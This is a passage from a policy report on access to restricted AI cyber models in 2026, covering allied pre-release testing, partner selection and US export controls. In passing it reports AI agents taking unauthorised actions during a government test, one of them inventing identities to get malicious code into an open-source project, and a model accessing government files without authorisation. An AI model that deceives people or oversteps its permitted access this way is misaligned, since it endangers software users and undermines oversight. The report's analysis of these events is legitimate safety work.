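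The table below gives the ratings for four types of access. The full matrix also covers configuration, training data, evaluation results and computing infrastructure. The last column applies the ratings to a cyber test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that AISI reported a few weeks before September. Ticong reports that AISI turned on internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards for the test. The ratings in that column are based on the assumption that AISI used an interface and connected the model to outside tools, and the column shows the higher of the two ratings.

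| Risk | Sending requests | Reading internals | Changing internals | Tools and connections | AISI's test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | n/a | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | n/a | n/a | Low |
| Model manipulation | n/a | n/a | High | n/a | n/a |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | n/a | Medium |
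| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | n/a | Low |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | n/a | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | n/a | High | High | High |

Some of these ratings fit the test badly. The high rating for jailbreaks matters little when the safeguards are already off. A stolen AISI login would be worse than its "medium" rating suggests, because it would give the thief an unfiltered version of a model that is very good at hacking. The rating for access persistence is more useful because it points to a simple precaution, making every test account expire automatically.

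The matrix does not cover what actually went wrong. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them involving Mythos 5, according to Ticong. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Hurel and colleagues deliberately focus on risks from people and treat a model's own misbehaviour as a separate category. A developer that relied on their matrix alone would have guarded against theft of the model but not against the model's own actions on the internet.

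Their list of controls is still a sensible minimum for an allied test. It includes hardware security keys, logs of each session, staff vetting, and a contractual duty to report dangerous findings to the developer within a set number of hours. Most of these controls apply at any level of access. A test like AISI's also needs containment, such as a sealed copy of the internet or a person who approves outgoing actions. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls had contributed to the incident, paused some external cyber evaluations, and tightened containment and monitoring.

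### How Britain lost and regained access

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models in its first two years. It had good access well into 2026. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI could test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had otherwise restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review.

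Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that just a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

A parliamentary committee was meanwhile having trouble getting a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter dated 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and had only just received a reply. The date AISI proposed fell during a recess.

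In a letter to Byrne that month, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. This is a fair defence if Mythos 5.1 was a small update, but Anthropic claimed a large improvement in the behaviour that had worried AISI. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI could not check that claim before launch. Testing Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, was no substitute for testing Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1 blocks the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 permits.

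On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

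Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear from the October reports whether AISI would also receive Mythos 5.1, which had been in use for almost six weeks.

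Officials have confirmed some of this on the record, but the American side of the story rests almost entirely on unnamed people.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office and AISI's director, on the record |
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, on the record, and Anthropic's announcement that only US organisations had the model |
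| The White House asked for US testing first | An unnamed US official, and a British official whom Bloomberg did not name |
| The request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 | Nobody on the record |
| AISI can test the latest models again | Narayan, on the record |
| British lobbying changed Washington's mind | The Telegraph; Narayan credited the summit and work with the US government |

The evidence is weakest on whether the request led to Anthropic's decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* both present the request as the cause, but Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have followed it. In its launch announcement, which Stan quotes, Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to domestic and international partners,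 which is some indirect evidence of a link.

"Ban" is also a strong word for what Politico described. The unnamed US official said that testing at home first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is consistent with AISI's early access to Astra if American testers went first and finished in time. On this reading, Washington was insisting on testing first, and Britain's loss depended on how long the American tests took.

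### AISI and CAISI

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Five large developers have testing agreements with CAISI, and one of them, Microsoft, has signed a similar agreement with AISI, Reuters reports. The United States also belongs to an international network of testing institutes that AISI coordinates, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

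The two bodies have different strengths. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the search for hidden flaws in adversaries' AI systems. Its agreements allow it to use classified facilities, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that it has fewer people and less computing power than the companies whose models it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. CAISI could run the classified tests while AISI tests for loss of control, and each could repeat a sample of the other's work.

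Good relations between the testers do not guarantee access, however. The September request reportedly came from the White House, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Whether the home government should test first

The US official told Politico that Washington wanted to review each model and make sure American systems were secure before partners received it. If a new model can break into a federal network, the government would want to fix the vulnerability before more people can use the model.

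A second reason is to protect company secrets, because each extra tester adds logins, staff and stored results to guard. AISI's experience with Mythos 5 also shows that an outside cyber test can reach real systems, but no official is reported to have given this as a reason for the request.

The official's remaining explanation, "because they're American companies", may be why the US government thinks it is entitled to go first, but it gives no reason to think an ally's test would be dangerous.

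Both security reasons are stronger for some forms of access than for others. If AISI works through an interface, no copy of the weights leaves the developer, and the developer can watch the test and close the account. Excluding British testers also would not prevent theft from the developer itself, whose own security may be weak. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

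It is also hard to say when American systems would be secure enough. The security firm VulnCheck could identify public fixes for only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic's programme had found. If allies had to wait until the repairs were finished, they would wait far longer than 30 days. The argument for securing American systems first supports a short head start for the most urgent repairs, with a fixed end date.

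One reason to let an ally test a model early is that a single team misses faults. Suppose a model has ten serious faults and each team has a 60% probability of finding any given one. One team misses four of them on average. If a second team works independently, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 1.6 faults remain on average. The benefit disappears if the second team finds the same faults as the first, so an ally should bring different tests. The unauthorised actions that AISI recorded in its Mythos 5 test are an example of what another team can find.

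Allies also have their own defences to prepare. After AISI tested Mythos Preview, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, published an open letter urging business leaders to respond to the new threat. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* dates the letter to 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model. Waiting does not keep an ally safe from American models either. In the week of the Politico report, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard.

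On balance, the arguments for going first are better reasons to set careful conditions on an allied test than to postpone it. They are strongest against giving allies the model's weights and weakest against letting them test it under supervision through an interface.

### Sequential and parallel testing

How many days an ally has to test a model before release depends on when it can start. Let *R* be the number of days between the start of the American review and release, and suppose the review takes the full 30 days that the June order allows. If the ally can start only after the review ends, it gets *R* − 30 days, or none if *R* is 30 or less. If both teams start together, the ally gets all *R* days. A compromise is to give the American team a ten-day head start, which leaves the ally *R* − 10 days.

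| Release after | Ally tests second | Ally starts after 10 days | Both start together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 44 days | 14 days | 34 days | 44 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 50 days | 60 days |

A developer under commercial pressure will probably release a model as soon as the American review ends. An ally due to test second then gets no time to test the model before release, even if nobody refuses it access.

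Suppose the ally needs 14 days to test and would like 16 more to warn its hospitals and banks. With parallel testing, it can do both before a release on day 30. With sequential testing, the developer would have to hold the model until day 60 to give the ally the same preparation time. Giving the United States a ten-day head start would move the release to day 40, so it would get most of the benefit of testing first with only a ten-day delay for the developer.

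These figures assume the longest review. If the Americans finish in 12 days, an ally that tests second still has 18 days before a release on day 30, which may be how AISI tested earlier models. With parallel testing, the developer may keep changing the model during the 30 days, so an early result may not hold for the version that customers receive. The ally would need a few days at the end to repeat its most important tests on the final version.

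### Signs that allied testing is failing

Late access is the easiest failure to see, because an ally can compare the date it first receives each model with the release date. Britain, for example, had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. An ally can also record the kind of access it gets, since a shift to shallower access would be a less obvious warning. If a developer that used to provide models with safeguards off began to offer only the public interface, the ally could test the same number of models but would learn less from each test.

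It is harder for outsiders to tell when a tester has no right to publish. AISI has published findings on Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests it has some freedom to do so. The Astra findings appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the release. Yet the British government is reluctant to disclose which models AISI has tested. When an MP or peer asked in January whether AISI had received the latest models from four companies, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily distinguish a model that AISI never received from one whose results it kept private. Publishing a list of tested models some weeks after each release would solve this without revealing dangerous details.

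Testing would fail most seriously if it had no effect on the release decision. Since AISI cannot block a release, its influence depends on whether developers act on what it finds. Anthropic's changes to its defences in 2025 are evidence that they sometimes do, although that evidence comes from Anthropic itself. A developer could make this easier to judge by stating, for each serious finding, whether it fixed the problem, delayed the release or accepted the risk. If testing never changes release dates or safeguards, it gives the ally early warning at most.

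## Choosing which countries and organisations get a restricted model

A government can learn what a model can do by testing it, but testing doesn't fix the flaws in the software that the country's hospitals and banks run. Somebody has to use the model to find and repair those flaws, so a developer that restricts a model has to choose who may use it and on what terms. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made most of these choices themselves, although the US government's role grew during the year.

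### Countries, organisations or individuals

A developer can approve a whole country and let its government pick the agencies and companies that will use the model. The government knows which of its power stations and banks matter most, and it can prosecute anyone who misuses the access. Its voters can also hold it responsible for the choice, which they cannot do with a foreign developer. But the government may give the model to an agency with weak security, or to an intelligence service that wants to use it for attacks.

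A developer that approves organisations one by one can check each applicant's security and purpose, and can admit a company without giving access to its government. The drawback is the work of reviewing so many applications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. One reviewer deciding one application every working day would need about 900 years to get through 200,000.

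Approving individuals gives access to people whom a list of organisations would miss, such as the few volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. But an individual is harder to supervise than a company and may have no colleague who would notice misuse. Both companies verify individuals' identities and, with few exceptions, don't give individuals access to the most permissive tiers.

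A scheme can combine these methods. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood in early December, an organisation applies for access and its administrators then assign that access to named staff. The higher tiers limit how many staff can have access.

### Exposure, security or alliance

The developer also has to choose among applicants, and it can do so by exposure, meaning how much harm an attack on an applicant's software would cause. A patch to shared software protects everyone who installs it, so a developer with few places can protect the most people by choosing the applicants who maintain the most widely used code. In June Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

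A threshold of that size suits software vendors with customers around the world. A power company that serves only its own country of five million people could not reach it, even if an attack on the company would black out the whole country. Most countries have fewer than 100 million inhabitants, so their national services would mostly get help through a vendor that qualifies. A developer could correct this by also admitting organisations on which most of one country's population depends.

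Choosing recipients by their security standards helps prevent leaks. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 22% for 50 recipients and 63% for 200. To grow from 50 to 200 without adding risk, a developer would have to cut each recipient's chance to about 0.125%. Strict security requirements help, but meeting them costs money, and a small water utility may need the model most and be least able to meet them.

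Restricting Mythos Preview to a small circle in April did not keep unauthorized users out. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group got in through an outside contractor's environment on the day the model was announced. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the case later in April. Anthropic was still investigating the report but said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

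If the reports are right, choosing fewer partners would not have prevented this leak, because the group got access through one of the developer's own suppliers. The count *n* should therefore include the suppliers of the developer and of every partner. The developer can end such access once it knows about it, but this group apparently kept it for about two weeks.

Developers may select countries by alliance because an ally is less likely to turn the model against the developer's home country and may already have secure channels for sharing what it finds. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind at the launch in April, writing in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

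A government can also force an organisation on its territory to hand over access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons why an applicant may not qualify, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody diverts the capability or compels access. These criteria name no countries, but a careful company could fail them because of where it is.

Who gets access depends on the criterion the developer uses. Imagine three candidates: a volunteer in Brazil who maintains a code library that banks everywhere use, a power company in New Zealand with old equipment, and a German manufacturer with excellent security whose software nobody else runs. A developer selecting by exposure would start with the volunteer, while one selecting by security would start with the manufacturer. A developer selecting by alliance would consider the power company and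 the manufacturer but not the volunteer.

### Project Glasswing from April to June

Anthropic first chose organisations based on their exposure. Its 11 named American partners were large cloud, device, chip and security companies, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

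In these first months, getting selected was a bigger obstacle than paying for access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750.

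Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published figures for each stage of that work.

| Stage of the open-source work by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
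|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Candidates that security firms or Anthropic had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that were real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Assessed candidates that were real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The model's estimates were fairly accurate. If the 62.4% confirmation rate applied to all 6,202 candidates, about 3,900 would be serious flaws. Repair was much slower, and only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. Anthropic said that maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, and that some patches appear without a public notice. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

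Organisations that own their code did better at fixing flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. These results support giving a restricted model to organisations that have both the code and the staff to repair it. A volunteer maintainer may benefit more from a paid engineer who checks reports and writes patches than from access to the model.

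On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. The new partners worked in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. They were based in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them. The names of countries therefore come from anonymous sources who spoke to the press.

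Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's expansion of Mythos access covers Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The new members reportedly also included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* adds Samsung and several financial bodies, including the payments network Swift. Swift may have been included because a flaw in its systems could hurt banks in countries that have no partner of their own.

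ENISA was to be the first EU body to get Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the company told the European Commission of its decision the weekend before the announcement.

### Poorer countries and the question of a mandate

None of the 15 countries on the reported list is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that is not rich. Anthropic says that it intends to expand its geographical reach "much further", and that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. The second point is persuasive for shared software, since a partner's patches also reach hospitals in Kenya. It is less persuasive for a ministry's own systems, because no foreign vendor will search them unless somebody asks and pays for it.

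Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access creates a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Their choices affect competition between security firms. The companies also allocate protection among states, though no government outside the United States has given them a mandate to do so.

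Anthropic defends its choices partly by saying that it does not make them alone. It says it worked for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before the June expansion. In May it also spoke of working with "US and allied governments". At the launch it suggested that an independent body combining the private and public sectors might eventually be the ideal place for such work.

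Consulting the US government gives the choice some public authority, but only the authority of one state, whose interests may differ from those of the countries left out. That government has since become more involved in the programme, which has come no closer to involving an independent body. After the June export controls, the government gained a direct say over lists of users. By October, it and Anthropic were jointly reviewing every new applicant for the company's highest tier, although Anthropic said they were working to make more organisations abroad eligible.

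A company also had a good practical reason to start with its own list. Waiting in April for governments to agree on one would have left defenders without the model in the meantime, and Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. But this does not justify keeping the names and the grounds for refusal private once the first emergency has passed.

### OpenAI's wider circle

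OpenAI divided access differently. Most approved defenders were to use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser filters, under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 7 May, OpenAI offered defenders responsible for critical infrastructure a limited preview of another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes this first version as trained mainly to refuse fewer security tasks, and not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary model.

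Four days later, OpenAI said it planned to give the European Commission's AI Office access to both models (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the company's dealings with governments, made the offer in a letter. The Commission welcomed the offer (Cyber Daily, 2026, *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model*). European companies such as Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA already had access to GPT-5.5 (TechRepublic, *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*).

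ENISA was admitted to Glasswing three weeks after this offer. Competition between the companies may have helped the EU, although the timing alone does not prove it. In any case, an ally with two possible suppliers depends less on the judgement of either.

By 22 June OpenAI had trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA, and described a growing partnership with Britain. It argued that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". That argument addresses Axios' complaint better than its list of partners does, because all six countries are rich and all six were also reported as home countries of Glasswing members. OpenAI's list covers partnerships with governments and institutions, while the press list covers the home countries of Glasswing's members, but both leave out much the same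 part of the world.

OpenAI also restricts access much more tightly for the most dangerous work. In August the company divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer filters, and Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its public safeguards, completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques. With Blue access it completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

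These figures come from OpenAI's own test, which it built from requests that models usually refuse. Blue can still be useful, since most defensive work doesn't need such techniques. But the number of organisations or countries in Daybreak is a poor guide to how many of them can do the work that Red permits.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak customers first, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports. In late November, OpenAI still kept Astra's standard safeguards on for Blue members and reduced them only for Red members. Red members needed further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model.

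On the day of Astra's launch, OpenAI also responded to the complaint that only large organisations can afford such tools. It committed $1 billion in credits, access and training to defenders such as water utilities, community banks and local governments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Credits remove the price barrier, but the training may matter more because a small utility still needs somebody who can judge a report and install a patch without shutting off the water.

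### Giving out results instead of the model

Developers can also share a model's output without giving access to the model itself. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Customers do not send the model free-form requests, and a person has to approve each patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. OpenAI's partner programme similarly gives access to security firms, which use it to protect their customers.

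For a country outside the allied group, the easiest help to obtain is probably having a security firm use the restricted model to check its software. The country needs a contract with the firm, and the developer does not have to trust the government with an unfiltered model. But attackers could use a list of flaws in a power company's software, so the firm has to check that the customer owns the code. The country also depends on a foreign firm that can see its weaknesses, and it cannot explore an unexpected problem as freely as it could with direct access.

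### Terms of access

After choosing a user, the developer has to say what the user may do. Both companies' terms from late November and early December now link permitted work to tiers. The higher tiers include work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Programme and tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Further limits |
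|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit on an organisation's users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users; background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Penetration testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |
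| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Standard safeguards stay on for Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, with a few existing exceptions | Separate approval and stronger checks |

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access in October without a new review for current models. Individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access to Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In eight months, Anthropic has gone from picking about 50 organisations to screening anyone who applies, though it keeps its closest review for a small top tier. The terms now matter more because Anthropic knows much less about a typical user than it did in April.

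Foreign governments can also apply, since Anthropic's terms for Red Team Access have a separate entry for government teams that is not limited to American agencies. These teams have to name their leader, give their approximate size, confirm that the owner authorises each test in advance, and show evidence of skill such as a professional certificate. However, the October guidance promised a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That rule would count against NATO, even though selecting by alliance would favour it.

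Logging lets the developer notice when a user goes beyond the permitted work. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, and by default people review the alerts from its automatic monitoring. This is a drawback for an ally, because the logs of a defence ministry's scans could amount to a list of the ministry's weak points, stored with an American company. Some organisations are exempt from retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud systems they control, which would suit governments better, but this option was not yet generally available in early December.

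How much outsiders gain depends on the rules on sharing. At the launch, Anthropic asked partners to exchange information and good practice "to the extent they're able", and promised a public report within 90 days. The wording of that request would let a security firm keep a useful method from its competitors. A stricter term would require each partner to report any flaw in shared software to the software's maintainers within a fixed number of days, so that outsiders get the patch too.

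Anthropic and OpenAI mostly limit approved users to working on systems that those users own or have permission to test. A security firm that wants to serve customers with Anthropic's models needs additional approval for each service. Neither company grants access on the basis of payment alone, and under OpenAI's terms a purchase does not guarantee approval.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant it refuses can apply again after seven days, but the terms provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. Quick withdrawal is sensible when an account may be in the wrong hands, but harder to justify when a national cyber agency is halfway through repairing a power grid. The developer could cut off suspicious accounts immediately and still be required to give the agency a written reason and a quick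 outside review.

### How a poor choice shows

The number of partners is a weak measure of whether a developer chose them well. A partner that finds 400 serious flaws and repairs 20 has a secret list of 380 unrepaired flaws that somebody could steal. The developer should compare repairs with findings for each partner, and give more help or less access to those whose backlog keeps growing. VulnCheck's low count of public fixes suggests that the gap between findings and repairs deserves attention.

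The developer can also spot problems by checking how accounts are used. An organisation that hardly uses its access adds a risk of leakage but little protection, and its place could go to another organisation. Requests at unusual hours or from unfamiliar devices may mean that an unauthorised person is using a login. The April incident suggests that the developer should look for the same signs in its contractors' accounts.

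Unfair selection is harder to detect because the public hears about some of the organisations that get access but almost none of those that don't. Developers could publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals by country, with the general reason for each refusal, without naming applicants. If applicants from poorer countries were mostly refused because of weak security, funding and training could help them. If they met the security standard and were still refused, the reason would be how the developer or Washington viewed their governments.

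## Using export controls and other law to close or open access

A developer can serve its approved users only as long as the law allows. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models, and two weeks later it decided which organisations could regain access to one of them. The European Union gained its own legal powers over such models in August. Those powers apply to models on the European market, so they help least when a developer keeps a model off that market.

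### How an export rule can reach a model on a server

Governments designed export controls for goods that cross borders, such as machine tools and chips, but a restricted model usually stays on servers in the United States even when an engineer in Lyon uses it.

American export law covers goods and also "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company that emails a controlled blueprint to someone in Lyon has exported it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

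The regulations also apply inside the United States. If a Californian company shows a controlled blueprint to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France, called a deemed export, because she could take the knowledge home. People on work visas count as foreign persons, but American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not. A control on an AI model can therefore shut out some of the developer's own researchers, as well as foreign staff at an American customer.

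The number of people an export control affects depends on what the government treats as the export. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

| What counts as the export | Who needs a licence | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone abroad who gets a copy, and foreign staff who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
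| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who would receive them | A total ban makes sense only if the safeguards are too weak to stop such answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

BIS can impose a control overnight, without consulting the public first, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to control sales to particular buyers in China, but had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

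### From the order of 12 June to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain what danger had prompted the order.

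Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans the order did not cover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows at most a user's location, and even a good check would have left the company exposed to penalties. For example, if 100 million users were foreign and a check caught 99% of them, a million people would still have had unlicensed access.

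Some people use Anthropic's models without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build the models into their sales platforms and coding tools, which pass on employees' requests. To comply by blocking users selectively, Anthropic would have had to rely on each of these customers to know the citizenship of its staff and contractors.

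Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex listed more than 100 organisations, all of them American companies or institutions, including government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5.

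Access to Mythos 5 now depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A German engineer at a listed bank in New York could use the model. An unlisted hospital in Munich needed a licence even if its engineer was American, because the order also covered every foreign destination.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". In Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies.

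Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Sobhan (2026) gives the conditions in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, based on a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

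| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | US organisations; Anthropic was still arranging access for other partners on 30 June |

An order about two models thus led to commitments that also cover later ones. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside a large amount of computing power for government research. These commitments may help explain why the company coordinated with the US government in September over foreign access to Mythos 5.1, although nobody has confirmed a connection.

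### Whether foreign partners kept Mythos Preview

Glasswing's foreign partners probably kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said on 12 June that the order would not affect access to "all other Anthropic models". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a passage of Lutnick's letter that imposes the licence requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name.

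But the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's statement did not name Mythos Preview, and another passage of the letter refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which a cautious lawyer could read more broadly. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities but did not specify which model they had been using.

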